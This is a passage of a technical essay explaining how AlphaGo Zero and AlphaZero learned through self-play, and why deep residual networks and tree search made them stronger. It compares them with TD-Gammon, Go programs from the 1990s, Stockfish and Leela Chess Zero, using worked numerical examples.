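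Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search tries them 400, 1,000 and 200 times, so π is 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. The network predicts v = 0.2, and the player to move goes on to win.

| Part of the loss | Now | If the network matched its targets |
|---|---|---|
| (z − v)² | (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 | 0 |
| −Σ πₐ log pₐ | 1.13 | 0.90 |

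Training will raise v and shift probability from A and C to B. The second part can't fall below 0.90, because the search divided its visits among the moves.

AlphaGo Zero's network gets far more information from each game than TD-Gammon's did. TD-Gammon learned only about results, while AlphaGo Zero also learns how highly its search rated each move in every position. Schraudolph and colleagues had also given their network more information per game, with a result for every point on the board.

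All three DeepMind programs also used a different value target, comparing each prediction with the game's final result rather than with a later prediction. This corresponds to λ = 1 in TD(λ), the end of the range that had seemed to work worse for Tesauro, and it avoids the backward build-up of errors that had worried Thrun.

### Variety without dice

AlphaGo Zero had two sources of randomness to keep it out of the narrow play that Tesauro had feared in games without dice.

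For the first 30 moves of each training game, the program picked each move at random, using the probabilities from the search. In the example above, it would play A a quarter of the time. After that, it always played the move that the search had tried most often. The games therefore started in many different ways, but their results reflected the program's best play from then on. Schraudolph's network had played partly at random throughout the game.

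The other source was noise in the search. Before each search, the program mixed the network's probabilities for the current position with random ones:

```
P = 0.75 p + 0.25 η
```

Here η is a random set of probabilities that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. DeepMind set the distribution's parameter to 0.03, so a few moves receive most of the noise. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of only 0.1% and the move receives 40% of the noise. Its probability for the search becomes 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.4, or about 10%, so the search will explore it properly. If the move turns out to be bad, the search soon drops it, and the program is unlikely to play it. If it is good, it gets many simulations, and the network learns to give it a higher probability.

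Both measures resemble Tesauro's own proposals, and they are simple enough for a 1990s program, except for the search that the noise depends on. Silver and colleagues report no run without them, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the success.

### AlphaGo Zero's results

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The shorter run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After three hours the program played mostly to capture stones, like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it had learned to account for territory and judge which groups of stones would survive. It learned very late to read "ladders", long capturing sequences that are one of the first things human players learn. DeepMind had given the original AlphaGo a handcrafted feature for ladders.

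AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, the two played a match under the time limits used in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0, although it ran on one machine and AlphaGo Lee ran on many.

AlphaGo Zero's longer training run took about 40 days and 29 million games, with a network about twice as deep. It then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, with two hours of main time for each side. AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. In a separate tournament at 5 seconds a move, the ratings were 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 3,144 for the version that had played Fan Hui.

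| Program | Human games | Handcrafted features | Rollouts | Networks | Search in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (Fan Hui match) | yes | yes | yes | two | no |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | yes | yes | two | partly |
| AlphaGo Master | yes, at the start | yes | yes | one | yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | no | no | one | yes |
| AlphaZero | no | no | no | one | yes |

AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master is better evidence about the role of human knowledge than its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Lee differed from AlphaGo Zero in almost everything, including network design, which alone made a large difference. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method and kind of network as AlphaGo Zero, and differed mainly in its use of human games, handcrafted features and rollouts. Its defeat shows that a program could play at the highest level without any of these, but not that they were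 harmful, since the two programs may not have had equal training.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games alone. It played better at first, but the self-taught network overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves (54.3% correct, against 49.0%), but the self-taught network was better at predicting who would win professionals' games (an error of 0.177, against 0.207).

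### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the method to three games, training a separate network for each. They made few changes:

- Chess and shogi can end in draws, so AlphaZero predicts the expected result, with a draw counting as 0, where AlphaGo Zero predicted the chance of winning.
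- AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing, which gave it eight training positions for every one it played. Chess pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero makes no use of symmetry in any game.
- There is no 55% test. The latest network always generates the games.
- The settings are the same for all three games, apart from the learning-rate schedule and the noise. The noise parameter is 0.3 in chess, 0.15 in shogi and 0.03 in Go, because a typical chess position has far fewer legal moves.

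AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. It then played 100 games of each, with one minute per move. In chess it beat Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. In shogi it beat Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. It did not play the stronger 40-day version, so the Go result shows only that the general method did at least as well as the specialized one at a similar stage of training.

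AlphaZero improved at chess through self-play until it was stronger than Stockfish, without dice and without a test to hold back weaker networks. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in the full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, that independent training runs all reached similar strength. The stagnation in draws that Pollack and Blair suspected could occur is therefore not a general feature of self-play in chess, though it may still affect a weaker method.

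### The dispute over Stockfish

Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the 2017 match. In a statement quoted in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, said the fixed minute per move wasted the work put into Stockfish's time management, which allots more time to some moves than others. He said the version used was a year old, ran on more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested, and had too little memory for positions it had already examined. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) carried a similar complaint about the time limit, which hardly any chess competition uses.

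The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware in the same article by Doggers, saying that AlphaZero had in effect used a supercomputer and Stockfish a laptop. Marco Costalba, a Stockfish developer, was less critical. He agreed with the objection to the time limit but called such points "secondary aspects" of a huge achievement, in a comment that a forum user copied into *AlphaZero paper discussion (Mastering Go, Chess, and Shogi)*.

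DeepMind ran a new match for the full paper, which appeared in *Science* in December 2018.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's threads | 64 | 44, on 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
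| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| Implied Elo lead | about 100 | about 52 |

According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish now had the settings from its 2016 championship final, including tables of perfect play for endgames with up to six pieces. Silver and colleagues also ran matches against a newer version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening library, and from the championship's opening positions. AlphaZero won all of them. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, though McGourty (2018) notes in *AlphaZero really is that good* that it lost with a thirtieth.

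The rematch settles the main question, since AlphaZero won under conditions that suited Stockfish. But Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, and the implied lead fell by about half. Some of that may be due to other changes, since DeepMind had also retrained AlphaZero.

The hardware objection can't be answered as clearly, because the two programs need different chips. In *AlphaZero*, a post on DeepMind's website, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) compare each of the four chips that AlphaZero used in the match to a graphics card that anyone could buy, so it was not playing on a supercomputer. Training, however, used thousands of chips, which is why Romstad had called the much-quoted "4 hours of learning" highly misleading.

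### What earlier programs had relied on

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues acknowledge that self-play was not new, listing earlier programs that used it to play chess, checkers, backgammon, Othello, Scrabble and poker at a high level. They argue that all of these programs depended on human help. The programs used handcrafted features or handcrafted feature templates. Several also had piece values set by hand in advance, or weights trained on human examples. Some learned by playing against existing programs or from game records that such programs had generated.

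For Go, they name two successors to the work of Schraudolph and colleagues. The AlphaZero preprint by Silver and colleagues also covers chess, including NeuroChess and three later programs.

| Program | Game | Human knowledge | Training | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroGo | Go | network layout based on Go concepts such as territory | TD learning, self-play | weak amateur |
| RLGO | Go | all 3 × 3 patterns of stones as features | TD learning, self-play | weak amateur |
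| KnightCap | chess | table of attacked and defended squares, preset piece values | a form of TD learning, against a strong program | human master |
| Meep | chess | handcrafted features | a form of TD learning, self-play from random weights | beat international masters in 13 of 15 games |
| Giraffe | chess | maps of attackers and defenders | a form of TD learning, self-play | about international master |

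All the chess programs in the table used alpha-beta search. They show that self-play learning had produced much stronger players than NeuroChess before AlphaZero, at least when combined with good features and deep lookahead. Meep is the most striking example because it started from random weights. There was no comparable program in Go.

DeepMind's description fits the strongest earlier programs better than those that relied least on human help. The raw-board version of TD-Gammon and the plain Go network of 1994 used none of these aids. Researchers had therefore tried learning without human help before AlphaGo Zero, but had not reached the top level with it.

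### What the programs still knew

AlphaGo Zero had some built-in knowledge as well, and Silver and colleagues list it:

- the exact rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game;
- a scoring method that works even when players stop before settling every boundary;
- the grid of the board, which matches the layout of the network;
- the symmetries of Go, under rotation, reflection and an exchange of colours.

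The list leaves out settings that DeepMind had tuned for Go, such as how widely the search explores, though the paper describes the tuning elsewhere. The program did not use the rule, present in all earlier Go programs, against filling the spaces that keep a player's own stones alive.

AlphaZero's list omits rotation and reflection but adds details of the rules of chess and shogi, such as whether a player may still castle. It also adds the typical number of legal moves, which is used to set the noise, and a maximum game length. AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero at Go, which suggests that the symmetries were convenient but not necessary.

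But the method can't run without the rules of the game. TD-Gammon needed them to list its legal moves. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before every move and needed the rules to determine exactly what position each simulated move would lead to. Such a simulator is easy to build for a board game, but most tasks outside games don't come with one, including the robot tasks that had made Kaelbling and colleagues pessimistic about learning from nothing.

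## Did deep convolutional networks supply what the earlier networks lacked?

Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski had applied convolution to Go by 1994, before DeepMind did, in the redesigned network that learned much faster than their plain one. The most obvious difference in the later networks was their size. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that earlier convolutional networks for Go usually had a single, fairly small hidden layer. Their best network had 12 layers and 2.3 million weights, while the redesigned 1994 network had fewer than 500 weights. The layer sizes that Silver and colleagues list for AlphaGo Zero's smaller network imply about 23 million weights, in a main stack of 39 layers.

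### How depth connects distant stones

A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters calculates new numbers for each point of the board from the numbers at that point and its eight neighbours. A second layer does the same with the first layer's output, so its result at each point depends on a 5 × 5 area of the original board. Every further layer extends the reach by one point in each direction:

```
area covered after n layers = (2n + 1) × (2n + 1)
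```

The centre of a 19 × 19 board is nine points from the edge, so after nine layers the output there can depend on the whole board. Opposite corners are 18 points apart, so the network needs 18 layers before the output at every point can depend on the whole board.

Eighteen stacked 3 × 3 filters cover the same area as a single 37 × 37 filter, but have 162 weights instead of 1,369. The stack can also combine simple patterns into complicated ones, because each layer works on what the previous layer detected. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, found that deep networks with many small filters gave a better trade-off between accuracy and running time than networks with fewer, larger ones.

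Go requires this reach because connected stones are captured together. A player captures a chain by filling every empty point next to it, so one empty point at the end of a long chain can save a stone at the other end. A network with one convolutional layer can detect fragments of the chain, but it can't easily identify them as parts of the same chain. In a deep network, that information can travel along the chain, one point per layer. Ladders are harder still, because the capturing sequence can run diagonally across the whole board, and one stone in the far corner may determine whether it works.

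The plain Go network of 1994 was fully connected, so it had whole-board reach but no shared weights. A deep convolutional network has both.

A network with enough reach to cover the board won't necessarily learn to use it. The 12-layer network of Maddison and colleagues had a reach of about 13 points, enough to cover the board from the centre, but its moves sometimes suggested an error about whether a large group would survive. AlphaGo Zero's 39 layers gave it much more reach than the board requires, and it still learned ladders late in training.

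### Training a deep stack

Adding layers was an obvious idea, but the usual training methods worked badly on deep networks. Glorot and Bengio wrote in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010) that apparently nobody had trained deep networks successfully before 2006.

Part of the trouble came from the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which TD-Gammon used in its hidden and output units. Training works backward from the error at the output, and each layer multiplies the correction by the slope of its function. This function's slope is never more than 0.25, and at s = 5 it is only 0.007. If the weights don't change the size of the correction, ten such layers reduce it to a millionth of its original size at best. TD-Gammon had only two such layers, so the problem hardly affected it.

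Rectified units use max(0, s) instead. Their slope is 1 whenever s is positive, so the correction passes through an active unit at full size. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot, Bordes and Bengio reported that these units matched or outperformed the hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped function. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used these non-saturating units to speed up the training of an image-recognition network with 60 million weights. In Go, Clark and Storkey found rectified units only slightly better than the hyperbolic tangent.

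In *Batch Normalization*, published in February 2015, Ioffe and Szegedy observed that whenever the early layers change during training, the later layers receive numbers in a different range and have to readjust. Their method takes a unit's values over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four positions, the next step receives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then applies a learned scale and shift, so it can undo the normalization where that helps. An image-recognition network trained this way matched the original's accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. The method would not have fitted easily into TD-Gammon, which changed its weights after every ply and so had no batch to average over.

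Residual connections, which appeared in December 2015, deal with a different difficulty. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that adding layers to an already deep network could make it worse, even on the examples it had trained on. In principle this should not happen, because the extra layers could simply pass their input on unchanged. Ordinary training failed to find that solution. He and colleagues therefore added a shortcut around every pair of layers, so that the pair computes

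```
output = F(x) + x
```

where x is the input and F(x) is what the two layers calculate. If the best thing to do is nothing, the layers only have to push F towards zero. The table shows the percentage of images that each network misclassified.

| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without shortcuts | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With shortcuts | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The shortcuts add no weights and made almost no difference at 18 layers. Without them, the 34-layer network did slightly worse than the 18-layer one, but with them it did clearly better. All four networks used batch normalization, and the corrections reaching their early layers were reasonably large, so He and colleagues doubted that vanishing corrections caused the deeper network's worse result without shortcuts.

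Connections similar to shortcuts were in use before residual networks. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" mentions an early practice of connecting a network's input directly to its output. The redesigned Go network of 1994 had such connections, but they skipped only one hidden layer, so there was no depth problem for them to solve.

The Go programs could do without the two later techniques. Maddison and colleagues trained a 12-layer network with rectified units before either existed. In March 2016, AlphaGo Lee still had 12 convolutional layers and no residual connections.

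### Predicting expert moves

In December 2014, two groups independently reported that deep networks could play respectable Go without search. Both groups trained their networks to predict the moves of strong human players, then had each network play the legal move to which it assigned the highest probability.

Clark and Storkey of the University of Edinburgh trained an eight-layer convolutional network for about four days on one graphics card. It predicted 41.1% of moves in a collection of professional games and 44.4% in games between strong players on an internet server. The best earlier results they knew of were 36.9% and 40.9%. Earlier move predictors had mostly been poor players, but this one won between 85% and 91% of its games against GNU Go, a free program built from hand-written rules. It also won 12% to 14% of its games against Fuego, a much stronger program that used Monte Carlo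 tree search. In almost every case, making the network deeper or wider increased its accuracy, and running time was the main limit. Networks without convolution were much harder to train and gave worse results.

Maddison and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on the same games, which makes theirs the more useful experiment here.

| Layers | Filters per layer | Expert moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go | Implied Elo difference |
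|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% | −580 |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% | +80 |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% | +290 |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% | +500 |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% | +620 |

By this rough conversion, widening the three-layer network added about 660 points and deepening it to 12 layers added about 530 more, so width mattered at least as much as depth. But depth required fewer extra weights, because quadrupling the number of layers only roughly quadruples the weights, while using eight times as many filters can multiply the weights between two layers by 64.

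One of the researchers, a strong 6-dan amateur, predicted about 52% of the moves in a sample of the same positions, so the largest network did this task about as well as a good human. The network also won nearly half its games against Pachi, a tree-search program running 10,000 rollouts per move. Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay by a programmer who replicated AlphaGo Zero, places GNU Go at about the 25th percentile of casual players and the first deep networks at about the 75th percentile of human players.

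The gap in accuracy between the two groups is a poor measure of the value of depth, because Maddison and colleagues also gave their networks the recent moves as input. Players often reply close to the last move, so a network can predict many replies from the last move without evaluating the position. Clark and Storkey left out the recent moves for that reason. They cite a 2008 network whose accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8% without this information.

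Larger networks also benefited less from built-in knowledge. When Maddison and colleagues forced the filters to respect the symmetries of the board, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 44.3% in a three-layer network but fell from 49.6% to 49.4% in a wider network with six layers. Clark and Storkey gained almost two percentage points from a similar constraint in a network with four convolutional layers.

These networks copied experts, so they can't show that a program would have discovered the same knowledge by playing itself. They do show that a small network could play badly even after learning from expert moves. The smallest network in the table had more than 15,000 weights, at least 30 times as many as the redesigned network of 1994. It trained on 27 million positions and still lost nearly every game to GNU Go. More examples would probably not have helped, since even the ten-layer network scored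 almost as well on new positions (54.5%) as on those it had trained on (55%). The smallest network was limited by its capacity, and a network of the 1994 size would presumably have hit the same limit on the full board, however long it played itself.

The comparison is a little unfair to the older design, because Schraudolph's network rated the position after each move instead of choosing a move directly. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) notes that chess networks play better when they try every move and compare the values, but that advantage seems unlikely to make up for a gap this large.

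### AlphaGo Zero's comparison of four networks

In the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues tested the newer designs inside a full program. They compared AlphaGo Lee's network design with AlphaGo Zero's, changing two features separately. Each version had either 12 convolutional layers or a residual stack of 39, and predicted moves and results with either two separate networks or one network with two outputs. All four versions trained on the same 2 million games, taken from the end of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Each then played with AlphaGo Zero's search at 5 seconds a move.

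The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks into one added around 600 more. A player rated 600 points above an opponent should win about 97% of games. The residual network achieved its gain even though it could search fewer positions in the same time. Its 39 layers take more than three times as much calculation per position as 12 layers of the same width.

Joining the policy and value networks made move predictions slightly worse and result predictions better. Because one stack of layers serves both predictions, evaluating each position takes about half as much computation. Silver and colleagues thought it was more important that the shared layers must represent the position in a way that works for both tasks, which makes them less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. TD-Gammon had no policy network, so it could not have gained in this way.

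The network became deeper and gained shortcuts at the same time, so the 600 points for the residual design reflect both changes. He and colleagues' results for images suggest that the shortcuts alone would have done little at 12 layers and that they mainly made 39 layers trainable. The extra layers also extended the network's reach from 12 points on the board, less than its width, to 39. No run in the comparison separates these effects.

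Silver and colleagues also did not include a shallow network. All four designs were deep by the standards of the 1990s, so the comparison measures the difference between good and better networks at a very high level of play. It is also limited because the networks trained on the same games. A real self-play program generates its own games, and a weaker network would have produced weaker games to learn from. The gaps might therefore have been larger in a full run, or a weaker design might have caught up with longer training.

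The newer design also seems to help without self-play. After training on human games, AlphaGo Zero's residual network predicted 60.4% of human moves in the internet-server games, while a 12-layer network from the earlier AlphaGo work predicted 55.9%.

### Chess without convolution

In the AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues explain that Go suits convolution well because its rules are the same at every point and depend on which points are adjacent. They call chess "arguably, less innately suited" to it, since pawns may move two squares only from their starting row, castling differs between the two sides of the board, and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish at chess using a convolutional network, so the poorer fit did not prevent strong play.

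Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that recreated AlphaZero's approach, has since replaced convolution. According to the project's *2022 Progress!* (2023), the change began in 2022 with a new way of predicting moves based on attention. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer network, updates each square using information from all 64 squares, with weights the network calculates from what stands on them. Information about a piece on h8 can therefore reach a1 in one layer, whereas 3 × 3 convolution needs at least seven.

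Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that BT4, then the team's strongest transformer, was nearly 300 Elo points stronger than their best convolutional network when both played without search, though it had fewer weights and needed less computation. *Chessformer* (2026) compares two networks inside the full program, a transformer with 191 million weights and a convolutional network with 195 million that Leela had used in tournaments. In 2,000 games played at three time limits, the transformer added more than 100 Elo points. By comparison, Stockfish had gained about 46 points in the 14 months of work between versions 16 and 17. Leela, using a transformer, also beat Stockfish in the final of an online cup.

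The two tests used different networks, so the smaller gain with search does not mean that two thirds of the advantage disappeared. Search may also correct some of the convolutional network's mistakes, and the many draws in top-level chess shrink rating differences.

The strength of such a network without search is less certain. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) credits BT4 with grandmaster-level play from its policy alone, but the one match it adds is a 5–0 win over a human rated above 2100, well below grandmaster level. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* cites a program that reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess using only a Leela policy network, slightly smaller than the one the paper studies. The paper places this performance clearly below the best humans and far above most amateurs.

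A network that uses attention still needs information about the board's geometry. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) found that performance depended heavily on how the attention layers represented the positions of the squares, and *Chessformer* adds a component that adapts attention to the geometry of the game. The transformers also keep much of what made AlphaZero's network work. BT4 has 15 layers with residual connections, and it applies the same weights to every square, as convolution does. It drops convolution's restriction to neighbouring squares, a restriction that is probably a greater handicap in chess, with its long-range pieces, than in Go.

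## How does tree search make a policy stronger, and was this known in the 1990s?

A better network learns more from its training targets, but it can't supply them. AlphaGo Zero got its move targets from tree search. Researchers in the 1990s also used search, and two of them showed in backgammon how much stronger it could make a policy. Their published results don't include the next step, which was to train a network on the stronger play.

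### Policy iteration

Policy iteration is a classic algorithm that repeats two steps. Policy evaluation estimates the value function of the current policy, which is the expected result if the program keeps playing as it does now. Policy improvement uses those values to build a better policy, in the simplest case by choosing the move with the highest value.

Suppose a program would win 50% of games from some position by following its policy, but 60% if it first made a different move and then returned to the policy. Switching to that move improves the policy, and the program can do the same wherever it finds a better move. Against an opponent who keeps playing the same way, the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every position. The program then evaluates the new policy and looks for more switches. If it can store an exact value for every position, this process ends at the best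 possible policy. In chess and Go it has to estimate the values, so the guarantee no longer holds.

TD-Gammon roughly fits this scheme. In training, TD learning was the evaluation step and the one-ply choice of moves was the improvement step. If a move was good because of something that would happen six plies later, TD-Gammon could learn this only after the information had propagated back through the value function over many games.

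Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as approximate policy iteration in which Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) helps with both policy improvement and policy evaluation. MCTS improves the policy by looking many plies ahead. It also chooses the moves in training games, so the results of those games measure the strength of the improved policy rather than the old one.

### Fifty simulations of one position

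Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree. At every position it takes the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

```
score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))
```

Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found for move a, or 0 if none has tried it. P(a) is the prior, the probability that the network gives the move. N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N is the total for all moves in that position, and the constant c sets how widely the search explores. The second term is large for moves with a high prior that the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as N(a) grows, so in the long run the choice of move depends mainly on Q(a).

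When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, producing prior probabilities for the next moves and a value for the position. The program then includes this value in the average for every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

Suppose a position has three moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them priors of 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every visit to A returns a value of 0, every visit to B returns −0.2 and every visit to C returns +0.6. The network prefers A, but C is much better. Let c = 1.5.

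All the scores are 0 at the start, and the first simulation goes to the move with the highest prior, A. So do the next two. The fourth tries B, finds −0.2 and loses interest. After six simulations, A has had five visits and C none, and the scores are

```
A:  0 + 1.5 × 0.70 × √6 / 6 = 0.429
C:  0 + 1.5 × 0.12 × √6 / 1 = 0.441
```

The search therefore tries C in the seventh simulation, which returns +0.6. C's score rises to 0.84, against 0.46 for A, and C receives the next eight simulations as well. C overtakes A in total visits at the twelfth simulation.

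| | A | B | C | Average value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's priors | 70% | 18% | 12% | 0.036 |
| Visits after 6 simulations | 5 | 1 | 0 | −0.033 |
| Visits after 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.283 |
| Visits after 25 | 7 | 1 | 17 | 0.400 |
| Visits after 50 | 11 | 2 | 37 | 0.436 |

The last column shows the average value of the chosen move if the program picks moves in proportion to the priors or the visits. After 50 simulations, the moves have 22%, 4% and 74% of the visits, and these shares become the network's training target. If the network learned them perfectly, they would be its priors for the next search, and 50 more simulations would visit the moves 3, 0 and 47 times. A real network moves only part of the way towards each target, but repeated searches push it in the same direction.

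The target still gives A 22%, although C is clearly better. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain why. They proved that the visit shares approximate the policy y that maximizes

```
Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ × (distance of y from the network's policy)
```

The search therefore favors moves with high values, with a penalty for departing from the network's move probabilities. The penalty's weight, λ, falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so a longer search depends more on the values it has found. In the example, the exact solution after 50 simulations is 22.1%, 4.3% and 73.5%, almost the same as the visit shares. After 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero used, the solution would give C about 95%.

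### Averages and maxima

MCTS values a move by averaging the evaluations of the positions below it. Alpha-beta search instead uses the value of a single position, the one reached if both sides play their best moves. This rule is called minimax because one side picks the maximum value and the other the minimum. In the AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks better, because a network can be badly wrong about single positions. Averaging over a large part of the tree tends to cancel these errors, while minimax passes the largest ones up to the top.

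Suppose a player has 16 moves that are all really worth 0, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of the 16 estimates will typically be off by about 0.1/√16, or 0.025. Minimax takes the highest estimate, which will be about 0.18 too high on average.

Averaging cancels the network's errors only if they are independent. If the network misjudges a whole type of position, every estimate in that part of the tree is wrong in the same direction. Also, if the opponent has one strong reply among many weak ones, the average is too high until the search has concentrated its visits on that reply. Minimax can evidently cope with some network errors. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, report that all the top-rated conventional chess programs soon replaced their old evaluation functions with small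 neural networks.

### The network with and without search

Silver and colleagues measured how much search added to the strength of the finished AlphaGo Zero program. In a tournament, the network from the 40-day training run played without search, always choosing the move it gave the highest probability, and reached an Elo rating of 3,055. The full program, with the same network and 5 seconds of search per move, reached 5,185.

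By the Elo formula, a player rated 2,130 points below an opponent would win about one game in 200,000. That rate is too low to measure directly, and the rating comes from games between players closer in strength, so the exact figure means little. But the gap is much larger than the roughly 600 points gained from either change to the network's design.

The network alone rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which searched on 176 graphics processors. Most of the network's strength presumably came from search too, because it had learned from 29 million games in which search chose the moves. The 2,130 points therefore measure what search adds during play but not what it contributed to training.

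Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated these uses in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They worked with MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which searches in the same way but learns its own model of the rules. Some of the versions they trained used the full search only to compute training targets, some only to choose moves during training, some for both, and some for both and in the final tests. Across eight tasks, including 9 × 9 Go, they found that planning helped most during learning, both in computing targets and in choosing training moves. Looking just two steps ahead worked surprisingly well, even in Go. Most of the tasks were video games and simulated robots, so the overall result may understate how much search helps a trained program play a board game.

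### Rollouts in backgammon

TD-Gammon's network was fast enough that people could also use it to play a position out many times and average the results. In a short report, *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, Galperin (1994) proposed using such rollouts to choose moves during a game. A parallel supercomputer plays many games to the end from each candidate move, with a learned value function choosing the moves for both sides. The program then makes the move that won most often. Galperin found that the program with rollouts beat the same program without them 75% of the time.

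Two years later, Tesauro and Galperin, in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, explicitly described rollouts as a single step of policy iteration. Rollouts evaluate the existing policy, and picking the move with the best average result improves on it. The program does this only for the current position, rather than for every position as in ordinary policy iteration, so it can work during a game.

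The method took a lot of computation. The best moves for a roll often differ by only about 0.01 points, while the result of a single game varies by a point or more, so detecting the difference takes at least 10,000 games per move. Tesauro and Galperin saved time by dropping moves as soon as they were clearly worse than the leading move, or too close to it for the difference to matter. Each choice still required about a million decisions by the underlying player.

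They measured how many points per move each player lost relative to the best play on about 800 test positions. They estimated that the best humans would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move.

| Underlying player | Loss alone | Loss with rollouts | Error cut by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Linear function of the raw board | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 |
| The same, with random noise added | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 |
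| Linear function with a few handcrafted features | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 3.9 |
| Self-taught network, 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.00318 | 4.8 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, 80 hidden units | 0.0120 | 0.00181 | 6.6 |

The networks in the last two rows were at least a hundred times slower than the linear functions, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped those rollouts after 7 or 11 plies and used the network's estimate of the position instead of the final result. AlphaGo Zero's search also stops before the game ends and uses its network's estimate.

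The linear function of the raw board had learned from expert moves and played like a poor intermediate. In full games against TD-Gammon 2.1 playing at one ply, it lost 0.52 points a game without rollouts and 0.01 with them. Search alone therefore raised a weak player to about the level of a network that had trained on 1.5 million games.

The last row is the weakest evidence because Tesauro and Galperin graded the moves using rollouts from TD-Gammon 2.1 itself, which they warn makes the result suspicious. The 10-unit network is less affected by this problem, and its loss of 0.00318 was well below their estimate for the best humans. So by 1996, backgammon programs had shown that search could turn a moderate policy into a very strong one.

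### Why the improvement stayed out of training

At the end of their paper, Tesauro and Galperin say they are investigating two ways to train a network on rollouts. The first trains the network's value for each candidate position toward that position's average rollout result. The second trains its value for the position before the move toward the best candidate's average. They expected the second method to produce a different policy from ordinary TD learning, possibly one closer to optimal, because its targets came from the improved player. They report no results for either method.

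They don't say why the work had gone no further, but computing time is a likely reason. Even with a linear function, choosing a move took 5 seconds on 32 processors. At that rate, a game of 55 plies takes more than four and a half minutes, and the 200,000 games used to train the raw-board TD-Gammon would take about 21 months instead of two weeks. Rollouts give much less noisy targets than single games, so training might have needed far fewer positions, and shorter rollouts would have reduced the computation further. A small experiment was probably feasible at IBM.

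The programs' design may also have mattered. TD-Gammon had no policy network to train, so both proposals use the rollouts only to correct values.

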